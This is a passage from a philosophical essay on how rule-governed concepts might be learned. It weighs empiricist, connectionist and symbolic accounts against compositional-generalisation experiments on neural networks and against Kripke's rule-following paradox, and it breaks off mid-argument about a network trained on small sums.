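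Barsalou and Katja Wiemer-Hastings asked people to describe various concepts. For *bird* they used words like "fly" and "beach", and for *true* they used words like "belief" and "think", which fits the idea that abstract concepts draw more on inner states. Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller (2021), in *Modelling concrete and abstract concepts using brain-constrained deep neural networks*, point out that philosophers dispute whether looking inward can give a new word its meaning, and that explaining "true" by "belief" only exchanges one abstract concept for another.

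Jesse Prinz, whose *Furnishing the Mind* (2002) is the main philosophical defence of concept empiricism, also counts words among the materials from which people learn concepts. People hear and see words, so a remembered sentence is as perceptual as a remembered face. Someone who knows what horses and stripes look like can learn what a zebra is from the description "a striped horse". Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller cite an estimate that people learn about 80% of words from texts, without the thing in front of them. They cite another that people must learn the meanings of at least 10% of a vocabulary directly from experience before they can learn the rest from descriptions.

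If words count as sensory input, the sensory record of an evening at a chess club may include the sentence "it's mate because the king can't go anywhere". This makes the empiricist's task much easier, since the learner doesn't have to extract the rule from pictures alone. But the learner still has to understand the sentence, and explaining how they remember its sounds doesn't yet explain how they understand it.

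### A status as a hidden cause

The empiricist needs a different reply for roles and inventions, because a referee may look like anyone else. The reply is that a learner must keep track of more than appearance to predict what people will do.

Suppose a network learns from recordings of football matches to predict whether play will stop after a whistle. Half of the whistles come from the referee, and play stops. The other half come from a boy in the crowd, and play goes on. Engineers often measure a prediction's error by −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to what actually happened:

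treating all whistles alike: −log₂ 0.5 = 1
telling the referee's whistle from the boy's, with 99% confidence: −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.01

Training reduces this error, so it favours weights that distinguish the two whistlers.

At first the network might rely on the referee's black shirt to do this. Then one evening the referee twists an ankle, and an official in a tracksuit takes over. The official looks the same as he did a minute earlier, but now play stops when he blows a whistle. To predict the rest of the match, the network has to carry forward an internal state that depends on who is in charge after the handover. In statistics, a hidden variable is a quantity that is not observed directly but can be inferred from its effects. Being the referee could be a hidden variable, as could being the player whose turn it is or the purpose of an invention. Someone who watches a stranger place an unfamiliar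 metal gadget beside a bottle of wine can guess what will happen next if she has worked out what the gadget is for.

This is the empiricist's best reply to cases where two things look the same but differ in status. It doesn't require referees to resemble one another, only that being a referee make a difference somewhere in what people do. But a good predictor need not represent the status. A network could predict many matches well by tracking the person whom the players currently obey. That person is usually the referee, but a referee whom the players ignore is still the referee. If the training included recordings in which the league later punishes the players, distinguishing the two would improve the network's predictions. Other cases would do the same for other near-equivalents, so how many of these distinctions the network learns depends on which cases its training includes.

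Critics can also ask what is still empiricist about the reply. If anything a learner infers from its input counts as built from perceptual materials, then every concept qualifies, and calling a concept perceptual explains nothing. Buckner in effect gives up the claim about materials. He says the live dispute is over whether general-purpose or special-purpose mechanisms produce most of our categories. He even notes that DeepMind fed its Go program AlphaGo board positions in symbolic form. *Deeply Rational Machines* (Buckner 2023) develops the view into a theory on which general faculties, such as memory, imagination and attention, draw abstract knowledge from experience.

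This makes the view less sweeping and easier to believe. The claim is now that nobody needs inborn machinery specifically for games or obligations. Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in a review of Buckner's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, find the idea promising but complain that he doesn't formulate it precisely enough to yield testable predictions. The view still conflicts with the argument from sensory images, because a general-purpose learner that learned the concept of a referee from recordings of matches would be a counterexample to that argument, whatever we call its materials.

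### A network modelled on the cortex

Between 2021 and 2026, a group in Berlin simulated the learning of abstract concepts. Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller built a network with twelve areas, wired like parts of the human cortex that deal with vision, hand movement, hearing and speech. It learned without labels or an error signal, using Hebbian learning, in which units that are active together become more strongly connected.

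Each concept had three instances, and each instance was a pattern of twelve active units in the visual area and twelve in the motor area. For a concrete concept such as *hammer*, six of the twelve units were the same in all three instances. For an abstract concept such as *democracy*, each instance shared four units with each of the other two and had four of its own, so no unit was common to all three. The design follows Wittgenstein's remark that games resemble one another like members of a family, with no single feature shared by all.

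The researchers trained twelve copies of the network on ten concrete concepts and twelve on ten abstract ones, presenting each instance 4,000 times. They then counted the units that responded to more than one instance of a concept. Between the input areas and the central areas, where vision and action meet, this number rose by 42.3% for concrete concepts and fell by 21.1% for abstract ones. The network had formed a common core of units for instances of *hammer* but tended to represent instances of *democracy* with separate units. The result was nearly the same when the researchers halved the training for concrete concepts to rule out an effect of how often the common units had been active.

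Henningsen-Schomers, Garagnani and Pulvermüller (2023) added words to the training in *Influence of language on perception and concept formation*. Whenever the network received an instance of a given concept, the same pattern, representing the word, appeared in its hearing and speech areas. The researchers then tested the network on the instances without the words and measured how much more its responses differed between concepts than within one. For abstract concepts trained without words, this difference was almost zero. With words, it was slightly higher than for concrete concepts.

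*What is so hard about abstract words, anyways* (Dobler, Stroppa and Pulvermüller, 2026) uses three beautiful things to illustrate how a word can link features: a loved one's eye, a sunset and a dance. The eye and the sunset are round, the sunset and the dance involve motion, and the eye and the dance involve a person. Roundness therefore occurs with motion in only one of the three cases, but with the word "beautiful" in two. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between things that occur together, so each feature becomes linked to the word, and through the word to the other features.

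In their simulations, abstract concepts without a word never settled into a stable group of units, even after 10,000 presentations. Abstract concepts with a word did, but the network needed about 51 presentations on average to link the word to the concept, compared with 41 for concrete concepts. The parents' reports that the group analysed also show a delay in children, with an average age of about 20 months for the earliest concrete words and about 26 months for the earliest abstract words.

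These results support the empiricist claim that words can unite a category whose members share no single perceptible feature. They are weaker evidence that a network can learn a rule. The patterns for *democracy* contained nothing about who may vote or what a vote decides, and the researchers supplied the grouping by pairing all three instances with the same word. Children also depend on speakers who already group things correctly. Checkmates also have something in common, the absence of any legal escape, which a model of family resemblance leaves out. Dobler and colleagues acknowledge that associating words with instances may not be the main way people learn abstract concepts.

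### The past-tense dispute

The most famous attempt to show that a rule can be learned as a regularity concerned the past tense of English verbs. Speakers add *-ed* to regular verbs, and even young children do this with verbs they have never heard. About 180 verbs are irregular, such as *go*, whose past tense is *went*. Linguists had generally held that speakers form the regular past tenses with a mental rule and memorize the irregular ones.

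In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a network that formed regular and irregular past tenses without explicit rules. *On Language and Connectionism* (Pinker and Prince, 1988) describes the network in detail before criticizing it. The network had one layer of units for the verb's stem and one for its past tense, with a connection from every input unit to every output unit. Since a set of units has no order, Rumelhart and McClelland represented each word by its overlapping groups of three sounds. *Strip*, for example, became #st, str, tri, rip and ip#, with # marking the edge of the word. The actual units stood for features of the sounds in these groups. They started all the connection weights at zero and trained the network on pairs of stems and past tenses.

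The trained network produced *walked* from *walk* and *felt* from *feel*, and it gave past tenses for many verbs not in its training set. It also chose correctly among the three pronunciations of the regular ending, as in *walked*, *jogged* and *sweated*. Like children, it first got common verbs right, then began to make mistakes such as *bringed*, and later recovered. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule might be no more than an approximate description of what speakers do, and that a child need not discover that there are any rules.

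Pinker and Prince took this as a serious theory and raised several objections.

- The network works from sound alone, but *ring* and *wring* sound the same and have the past tenses *rang* and *wrung*. Similarly, someone who told a fib *lied*, while someone who went to bed *lay* down.
- A verb made from a noun is regular even if it sounds like an irregular verb. A baseball player who hits a ball that a fielder catches in the air *flied* out, and a general *ringed* the city with artillery.
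- Many languages form words by repeating the stem, roughly as in *boom-boom*. The network can memorise cases of this but cannot learn "copy the stem", because nothing in it stands for a stem regardless of its sounds.
- For the same reason, it may produce no past tense at all for a new verb that sounds unlike the ones it was trained on.
- It can easily learn patterns that no human language has. In this design, keeping the stem intact is just one mapping among many, and so is reversing it.

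They also rejected the explanation of the children's mistakes, because the network began to produce forms like *bringed* after Rumelhart and McClelland enlarged its training set from ten common verbs, mostly irregular, to 420, mostly regular.

The examples of *ring* and *flied out* resemble that of the rook that someone moves after the game is over. Two verbs sound the same, and a difference in their status decides which past tense is correct. An empiricist can fairly reply that the network had too little information, since no learner could tell *ring* from *wring* by sound alone, and children also hear what the speaker is talking about. Pinker and Prince anticipated this reply and argued that the meanings of the two verbs don't explain their past tenses, which could be swapped without affecting the rest of English. In their view, the past tenses depend on the verbs being different words,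 and a network that represents this difference relies on the idea of a word as a distinct item, which comes from the theory the network was supposed to replace.

*Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) reports that the network got only about 67% of stems right. But the most damaging objections concerned its design, and in 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a newer kind of network, which reads a word in order and then writes out its past tense, overcomes most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. Later studies found that such networks extend patterns in some of the ways that speakers do but not in others, depending on the language, the class of verb and the training. The 2025 paper looks at Spanish, where an irregular stem like the one in *tengo* ("I have") also appears throughout the present subjunctive (*tenga*), for no reason of sound or meaning. Transformers,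 the type of network behind today's language models, extended this pattern more readily than Spanish speakers did.

Pinker and Prince distinguished three possible relations between networks and rules. A network could carry out rules, much as a computer's circuits carry out a program, or it could replace them. The third possibility is that theorists still need symbols and rules, but very different ones from those linguists had proposed, because of what networks can readily compute. A network that produces accurate past tenses is compatible with all three. *LLMs' morphological analyses of complex FST-generated Finnish words* (2024) similarly concludes that large language models have acquired some implicit behaviour that accords with the rules of grammar, but that it is unclear whether they learn grammar as people do or use some other set of rules. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back at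 the dispute, credit the 1986 work with starting an enormous amount of research on English and other languages.

### Analogy and its limits

*Language Models Model Language* (2025) defends the connectionist view. It argues that finding and applying analogies is an essential part of knowing a language, in answer to the common criticism that language models merely apply learned patterns. Older programs that counted sequences of words couldn't recognise that "Anna likes cats" is analogous to "Lily loves dogs", since the two sentences have no words in common. A transformer can, because it represents words by lists of numbers learned from their use. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise argues that language models form new words by analogy.

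If this is right, associative generalisation can reach well beyond surface likeness. But "Anna likes cats" is also analogous in some respects to "Cats like Anna", and treating the two as interchangeable ignores who likes whom. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a 2024 conference commentary on Buckner's book, raises this kind of objection against networks that connect text with pictures. It reports tests of CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions. CLIP was right more than 92% of the time with simple phrases such as "red cube", but with relations such as "cube behind cylinder" it scored 0% on combinations that its training had left out. In another study, the image generator DALL-E 2 made pictures from descriptions of one thing acting on another or standing in some relation to it, and people judged that on average only 22.2% of the pictures matched. Other tests found systems that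 treated "cup to the left of bowl" and "cup not to the left of bowl" as nearly the same.

These tests covered models available up to early 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models and weaker still about what networks can do in principle. The commentary acknowledges that different training might fix the failures, but argues that an empiricist explanation of human thought must rely on training that resembles the experience people actually have. That is a fair demand on a theory of how the girl at the club learns, but it doesn't apply to whether a network could grasp checkmate after training quite unlike hers.

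The commentary also raises Jerry Fodor's problem for Hume. If a bell makes someone think of food, nothing in the idea of the bell records that the two went together in the past, so it is unclear how the past pairings bring about the present thought. Buckner answers by appealing to networks that generate images, but the commentary objects that producing a picture of a bell is a different task from getting from the bell to food. A connectionist could answer more simply that the past pairings changed the network's weights, which now carry activity from one pattern to the other. This explains why the second thought follows the first, but not how the two could combine into the thought that the bell is *not* a sign of food, which arranges the same ideas differently.

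## The symbolic view that concepts need variables and structured rules

Someone who can think that Ann is the referee of Bob's match can also think that Bob is the referee of Ann's. We would be surprised to meet a person who understood only one of these sentences. Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called this feature of thought systematicity and used it in a famous 1988 argument against neural networks as models of the mind.

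Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the symbolic view, on which a thought consists of symbols in a definite structure, much as a sentence consists of words in grammatical positions. The two thoughts about Ann and Bob contain the same symbols in different positions, so anyone who can form one has what they need to form the other. They argued that a network without structured symbols would have to acquire the two abilities separately, and might acquire only one. This matters for rule-governed concepts because their rules apply to whoever fills a role. The laws of football define what a referee may do, and someone who could apply them to Ann but not to Bob would have learned something about Ann rather than the general rule.

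*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument as a dilemma. If a network is not systematic, it is a poor model of human thought. If it is systematic, it merely implements a system of symbols, so studying it might show how a brain implements symbols but would not give psychologists an alternative to them.

David Chalmers replied in 1993 that the argument proves too much, because it also applies to networks wired to implement symbols, which everyone agrees engineers can build. Those networks have all the general features from which Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that networks cannot be systematic. That leaves only the weaker claim that nothing in the design of an ordinary network guarantees systematicity. Robert Hadley pointed out that symbols don't guarantee it either, since a programmer could write a symbolic system that accepts the sentence about Ann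 refereeing and rejects the reverse.

Paul Smolensky tried to give networks structure of their own. Suppose a network represents Ann by the numbers (1, 0) and Bob by (0, 1). Adding the two gives (1, 1) whoever is the referee, so the sum loses the difference. Smolensky's method also gives numbers to the roles, say (1, 0) for the referee and (0, 1) for the player. It multiplies each number for a person by each number for that person's role, and then adds the results:

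Ann referees, Bob plays: (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)
Bob referees, Ann plays: (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The totals now differ, and later layers can compute from them who has which role. Researchers still disagree about whether this is an alternative to symbols or a way of implementing them.

### Variables and the last digit of a binary number

Hadley's unsystematic program would need a rule specifically about Ann. A rule that applies to anyone needs a variable, a placeholder that the rest of the rule treats the same way whatever fills it. The simplest example of such a rule is the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input.

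In 1998 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used this function to show what ordinary networks lack. The learner sees binary numbers paired with themselves, so that 00010 goes with 00010 and 01010 with 01010. All the training numbers are even, which means that they end in 0. The learner then has to respond to an odd number, such as 00011. Marcus reported that people usually copy it without any trouble. The rule for changing weights (learning rate × error × input activity) explains why a simple network does not:

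1. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so the change in any weight leading from it is learning rate × error × 0 = 0. These weights keep their random starting values.
2. The last output digit should also be 0 every time. Training therefore adjusts the other weights into that output unit until the unit stays off.
3. When 00011 arrives, the trained weights favour a final 0, while the untrained ones add an arbitrary amount. A likely answer is 00010.

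Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, ran the task with the 32 five-digit binary numbers. Averaged over 100 runs, a network with no intermediate layers copied all the even numbers correctly but only 12% of the odd ones. They then made the network use the same weights at every position, as the filters of a convolutional network do. If training on 00010 raises the weight from the fourth digit to its copy by 0.06, the weight from the fifth digit to its copy now rises by the same amount. This network copied every odd number correctly.

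They did something similar with a task that Marcus and his colleagues had given to seven-month-old infants. The infants heard sequences with one pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and then paid more attention to new syllables in a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe". An ordinary network that had learned to tell the two patterns apart was right about new syllables 45% of the time, no better than guessing. With weights shared across syllables, the network was always right. In "wo fe wo", the inputs for "wo" are 1, 0, 1 because the syllable comes first and last. One shared filter can detect that sequence for any syllable.

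These results refute the assumption, held by many connectionists and their critics, that networks generalise only to inputs with some feature in common with the training examples. Mitchell and Bowers also concede much of what Marcus wanted. They agree that separately learned weights limit ordinary networks, and they describe variables and shared weights as two ways of imposing the same symmetry. A rule with a variable contains no particular syllable, while their network has a copy of the rule for each one. They worked out the symmetry each task required and built it in, so the network did not learn it from training. Marcus's own list of what a human-like mind would need innately includes the ability to recognise an object wherever it appears.

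Deciding what to build in is harder for chess. A rook moves the same way from every square, but a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row, and the edge of the board may trap a king.

People also depend on seeing the right correspondence between input and output. If every position had its own arbitrary pair of symbols and the output scrambled their order, so that "!h*7@" went with "8j?:y", people would find an unseen symbol much harder to handle.

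### Explicit rules, tacit rules and descriptions

No part of the network with shared weights stores an instruction to copy its input. Whether it has a rule for copying depends on a distinction that Aizawa (1994) draws in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* when criticising the philosophers Terry Horgan and John Tienson. A system has an explicit rule if it stores a representation of the rule, as a chess program might keep the laws of chess in a file. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes marks on a tape, can add two numbers with only the marks for those numbers on its tape. Its rules are tacit because they are built into the mechanism. A rule merely describes a system if it gives the correct output for each input but implies nothing about how the system produces it, as "the output matches the input" describes both the network and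 a photocopier.

By this standard, the network with shared weights has a tacit rule for copying, because the same mechanism operates at every position. The rule also describes the ordinary network when the numbers are even.

Horgan and Tienson wanted to keep structured symbols but give up strict rules for them. Their example was a basketball player deciding whether to pass or shoot, which depends on factors such as the speed and position of nine other players, the time remaining and the tempo of the game. They suggested that nobody could complete the list even in principle, so any generalisation about such decisions will have exceptions. Aizawa replies that strict rules govern a network's units, and once we say which patterns of activity stand for which thoughts, those rules also determine which thought follows which. Horgan and Tienson could answer that the result may be no better than an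 endless list of inputs and outputs, which they refuse to count as a set of rules. In any case, their example concerns choosing what to do. A chess player may consider any number of things in choosing a move, but whether the move gives checkmate depends only on the position and the rules.

Behaviour on familiar cases cannot show whether a speaker tacitly knows a rule or the rule merely describes what the speaker does. Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and how to combine them, while another might have learned the 100 sentences one at a time. Both would understand the same sentences. To tell them apart, Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence. Only the speaker who combines words should then understand the name with the other nine predicates.

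### Tests of recombination

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested neural networks in this way. They designed a small language called SCAN, whose 13 words form 20,910 commands. "Jump thrice", for example, means JUMP JUMP JUMP. When they trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. In another experiment, the networks were trained on "jump" only as a command on its own, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations. Anyone who understands "walk twice" and "jump" should understand "jump twice", but the networks got only about 1.2% of the new commands right, according to Russin and colleagues. After training on sequences of up to 22 actions, the best network got only 20.8% of the longer ones right.

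*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better on SCAN but made unsystematic errors. Other researchers changed the design so that one part of the network decided which word to attend to and another translated it. This raised the score with "jump" to 78.4%, and a similar design reached 98.8%. As with the binary numbers, the designers had supplied the relevant structure.

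In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) later tried to produce the same ability through training alone. They trained a transformer on 100,000 small learning problems, each with its own invented words and rules. In each problem, the network had to infer the rules from worked examples and use them to interpret new instructions. In the version they gave to 25 people, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so that "dax fep" meant three red circles. People gave the answer that the rules required 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. The same method cut the error rate on the "jump" commands from 99.27% to 0.22%. It still failed on all of SCAN's longer sequences, and Lake and Baroni acknowledged that it would not automatically extend to kinds of problem outside the network's training.

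*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) reports failures even within the range that the transformer had practised. The researchers' copy of the transformer got 95.2% of Lake and Baroni's validation questions right. They then gave the network examples of two rules, one that swaps the order of two things and one that preserves their order. It reproduced every example, but got none of the questions right that required swapping, preserving and swapping again. When the researchers asked about the inner and outer parts of the same questions separately, it got both right in 98.8% of cases. On the full questions, it mostly answered as if all three steps were swaps.

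Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network recombines familiar structures and has not abstracted the rules. This is good evidence for Fodor and Pylyshyn's weaker claim, because a mechanism with a tacit rule for swapping should apply it to the result of another rule as readily as to a new pair of words. However, the experiment used small networks with narrow training, and nobody has tested people on the same questions.

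Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, attribute much of the trouble to the training data. In their task, COGS, a network translates English sentences into logical notation. During training, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as the objects of verbs, and a transformer gets 0% right when they occur as subjects. Adding a different kind of phrase to the training data, such as "a man painting the spaceship", raised the score to 32.0% when it appeared in both positions, but gave 0.2% when it appeared only as a subject. Adding more sentences of the old kinds made no difference. They think a network needs to see several kinds of noun phrase in the same positions before it can treat noun phrases as interchangeable.

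A score of 32% is still far from systematic. Some researchers doubt that the test is fair, and one proposal is that training must include every logical form that can fill a given position. Moisio and colleagues object that people easily understand a long subject with a structure they have never seen, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a network. They also cite a 2025 finding that pretrained language models have no trouble with the test sentences, though these models' training data already included similar phrases as subjects.

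How a language model sets out its work can greatly affect its accuracy. GPT-3 got 16.7% right on a version of SCAN that tested new combinations when given an ordinary prompt, but 99.7% when given prompts that broke the problem into steps or gave easier examples first. Willkomm's network might also do better if it wrote down the answer to the inner part, since it could then treat the outer part as a separate question. A defender of the symbolic view could reply that the written answer is itself a symbol, which the network stores and reuses.

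### Where the symbols come from

If concepts are symbols, we also need to explain how people acquire them. Fodor used his "flurg" argument to reject the idea that people learn a concept by forming and testing hypotheses, since the hypotheses would already contain the concept. For many years, he allowed that people might learn complex concepts by assembling simpler ones. This could not explain how they acquire primitive concepts, which have no parts, and he thought most everyday concepts, such as giraffe and fork, were primitive. By 2008 he had withdrawn the exception for complex concepts and attributed the acquisition of all concepts to brute biological processes, which are more like a blow to the head than like weighing evidence.

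Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answer him separately on complex and primitive concepts. For complex concepts, they imagine a dancer who missed a class and works out a long sequence of steps by watching the others. After several corrections, she realises that she has left out only one move. She now has all her evidence but has not yet put the whole sequence together in thought, so she can learn the concept of that dance without already having it. Checkmate would be a complex concept on most versions of the symbolic view, and the girl at the chess club could assemble it in the same way if she already had concepts for a king, an attack, a legal move and "no".

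Their example of a primitive concept is zebra. A child sees zebras, records their shape and stripes, and links these to a new mental symbol. She also tends to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature, so she will stop judging an animal to be a zebra if she discovers that it is a painted horse. The child has tested no hypothesis about what "zebra" applies to, but the process, unlike a blow to the head, extracts information from the animals she meets and would have produced a different concept if they had been lions.

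Fodor objected that the child may learn facts about zebras and merely acquire the concept as a result. The ancient Greeks could think about stars while believing that they were holes in the heavens. Margolis and Laurence reply that Fodor claimed concept learning was impossible, so he cannot defend this by pointing to odd cases in which someone acquires a concept by luck. This seems right, though the model is designed for natural kinds. Referees share no hidden nature, so a child who learns what a referee is must be ready to take back her judgement for other reasons, such as learning that the league never appointed the man she called a referee.

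### What makes a symbol mean one rule

The zebra example relies on Fodor's own theory of what gives a mental symbol its meaning. Zebras activate the symbol, and horses sometimes do too, but horses activate it only because zebras do, whereas zebras would activate it even if horses did not. That is why the symbol means zebra and not "zebra or horse". The theory is much harder to apply to "no" and "every", since nobody can encounter an instance of "no". Yet the rule for checkmate depends mostly on words like these, and they are the part of thought that the symbolic view was supposed to explain best.

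Suppose an investigator found a structured sentence in the girl's head for the rule that a player is checkmated if their king is under attack and they have no legal move. The investigator would still have to explain why the symbol in the place of "no" means *no* rather than *no, in positions reached in fewer than thirty moves*. Adding a second symbol to specify how to read the first would raise the same question. Defenders of the view can instead appeal to a tacit rule and say that the symbol means *no* because of how the mechanism uses it.

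He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, try to show how a mechanism could settle on one rule for inputs of every size. They compare two learners that repeat a string of symbols backwards. The first stores each symbol under its position. Strings longer than those in its training contain new positions, and the training doesn't determine what it should do there. The second has a counter that rises with every symbol it receives and falls with every symbol it repeats. To find the next symbol, it only checks which one came in when the counter was last at the same value. With an alphabet of two symbols, it can face only eight situations, and strings of length two include all of them. He and Wu built a machine with a memory of the second kind and trained its controller on strings of at most five symbols. After they enlarged the memory, the machine reversed a string of a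 million symbols without error.

They apply the same reasoning to quus. A machine that adds in this way cannot start answering 5 when the numbers reach 57, because it would need a state that smaller sums never produce. But He and Wu note that a controller with spare states could count its inputs and change its answers beyond some number, so the result depends on limiting the machine's states. Even then, the result covers only an intact machine. If a worn part made the machine answer 5 whenever a number reached 57, its answers would fit quus. We could call those answers mistakes only if something besides the machine's behaviour made addition the rule it was supposed to follow.

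## The rule-following paradox and why it applies to every learner

It is hard to say what makes addition the rule that a machine is supposed to follow, and no easier to say it of a person. Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated the difficulty with the example of a schoolboy, and Saul Kripke developed it into a sceptical argument about the meaning of every word.

### The pupil who writes 1004

*Wittgenstein on Going On* (Ginsborg 2020) traces the long training of the boy in §185 of *Philosophical Investigations* from the beginning. He first copies the numerals from 0 to 9, perhaps with the teacher guiding his hand at the start. He then learns to continue the natural numbers while the teacher underlines figures to show him how the units and tens repeat. Later he learns to respond to the orders "+1" and "+2", and he does well with numbers up to 1000. Then the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series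 past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

When the teacher objects, the boy doesn't understand. He thought this was how he should do it, and he says he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he accepts all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that the boy naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, then 6 up to 3000.

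One could reply that the teacher meant him to write 1002. Wittgenstein asks whether she also meant, when she gave the order, that he should write 1868 after 1866 and 100036 after 100034. She wasn't thinking of those numbers, and nobody could think of every number in the series. She may have had a general instruction in mind, such as "write the next number but one", but the boy could interpret those words differently too.

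In §201, Wittgenstein states the paradox that no rule could determine a course of action, because any course of action can be interpreted as according with the rule. It could equally be interpreted as conflicting with the rule, so there would be neither accord nor conflict. He then says that the paradox depends on a misunderstanding. We give one interpretation after another, and each satisfies us only until we think of the next. An interpretation only replaces one expression of a rule with another, so it can't connect the rule to an action. There must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows in what we call obeying the rule, or going against it, in actual cases.

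He also accepted that our justifications run out. If someone asks him how he knows the way to continue a pattern, he can give a few reasons, but after that he acts without reasons and, in his words, obeys the rule "blindly".

Ginsborg distinguishes two groups of readers who disagree about what the example of the pupil shows. Kripke, Michael Dummett and Crispin Wright think it challenges the ordinary idea that a rule settles in advance what is correct. John McDowell and Barry Stroud think that Wittgenstein wanted to expose a false picture of understanding, and that the ordinary idea is fine once we give up that picture.

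### Sixty-eight plus fifty-seven

Kripke presented his version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so some such limit exists for each of us, and Kripke chose a low one for convenience. Someone asks Jones for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. In the past, he says, she used "plus" to mean a function called quus:

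x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of Jones's past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic says that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, the correct answer is 5. Kripke calls this suggestion "absolutely wild". But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and the sceptic asks her to say what that fact is.

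The skeptic asks only about past meaning because he and the person he is questioning must rely on what their words mean now to have the conversation. But if nothing made "plus" mean addition yesterday, nothing makes it mean addition today either.

Someone with ordinary doubts about induction might ask how Jones knows that the sun will rise tomorrow. They accept that there will be a fact about the sunrise, but question whether her evidence shows what it is. Kripke's sceptic, by contrast, allows Jones a perfect memory, a faultless mind and access to every fact about her behaviour and mental life. If she still can't find the fact that makes "plus" mean addition, he concludes that it doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a common reading of the sceptic's argument, though some philosophers dispute it.

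Kripke set two conditions for an answer to the paradox. The fact Jones cites must single out addition, so that 110 is correct for 55 + 55 and 125 for 68 + 57. It must also justify her answer of 125, which would otherwise be arbitrary. Most philosophers accept the first condition but disagree about the second, partly because they disagree about whether meaning something by a word places anyone under an obligation.

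### What Jones might point to

Her past answers won't help, since they fit both functions. Jones might reply that she never guessed a function from examples. She learned a procedure: count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. Kripke answers that the sceptic can reinterpret "count" as easily as "plus". Perhaps it meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless it was made by joining two heaps and one of them had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The same problem arises for adding in columns. Jones has met every single-digit sum that she needs for 68 + 57, but "carry the 1" could have meant *carry the 1 unless a number on the page has reached 57*. Any rule for interpreting the first rule can be reinterpreted in the same way.

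An image in her mind, such as a heap of three and a heap of four sliding together, would not settle which rule she is following, because it illustrates quus just as well as addition. Wittgenstein made a similar point about colour. Suppose a man picks out red things by choosing the colour whose image occurs to him when he hears "red". We can still ask how he knows which colour that is. An inner voice has the same defect, because it could guide him wrongly as well as rightly. Concept empiricists who explain thinking as re-creating perceptions therefore need to explain what makes one way of applying a re-created image correct.

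Jones could say that addition is simpler than quus. Kripke replied that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses only when there is already a fact for them to be about, and the sceptic is asking what that fact is. Besides, Jones knows, or thinks she knows, what she means without looking for the simplest account of her old homework.

The philosopher David Lewis gave simplicity a larger role. He thought some properties are more natural than others, and therefore more eligible to be what people mean. Instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not, and he wrote that "quadding is worse by a disjunction". On this view, simplicity is part of what makes it true that Jones means addition. Paul Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness applies both to physical properties such as electric charge and to mathematical functions. It's also unclear why we normally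 take Jones's word for what she means if facts about naturalness settle it.

A more popular answer is that Jones is disposed to give sums. She would have said 125 if someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, whereas a person who meant quus would have said 5. Kripke's sceptic has three objections to this answer.

- Jones's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. If the sceptic redefines quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, her dispositions fit both functions.
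- People can be disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions fixed what he meant, he would mean a function for which 28 is the right answer, and he could never be systematically wrong.
- A disposition concerns what Jones *will* say. If she means addition, what follows is that she *should* say 125, even if she is tired and says 115.

### A machine that embodies the function

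Wittgenstein doubted that someone could settle what they mean by building an adding machine and saying that they mean whatever function it computes. Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, traces these doubts back to the early 1930s. One of the examples was the pianola, a piano that plays from a roll of punched paper. If a hole in the paper meant whatever it made the pianola do, then in a pianola in bad condition it might mean a hiss or a bang. If we say instead that a hole means what it does to a pianola in good condition, we have to say what good condition is, and the natural answer is that the holes produce the right notes.

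Wittgenstein observes in §193 of the *Investigations* that when we look at a machine, or a drawing of one, its future movements can seem to be in it already. We forget that its parts could bend, break or melt. We don't imagine the cogwheels in a drawing slipping, because we read the drawing as showing how the machine is supposed to move. Raleigh explains that this reading assumes the distinction between working and malfunctioning that the machine was meant to provide.

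We usually make that distinction by asking what the designer intended, but the sceptic can ask what makes it true that the designer intended addition. Wittgenstein also imagined a calculating machine that came into existence by accident, and so had no designer to consult.

### A network trained on sums below 57

Suppose that engineers train a neural network on every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 56, which makes 57 × 57 = 3,249 examples. They give it one output unit for each possible total, from 0 to 112, and take the most active unit as its answer. After training, it gets every example right. Then they enter 68 and 57. The network can't answer 125, because it has no unit for 125. Suppose it answers 112. Now consider this function:

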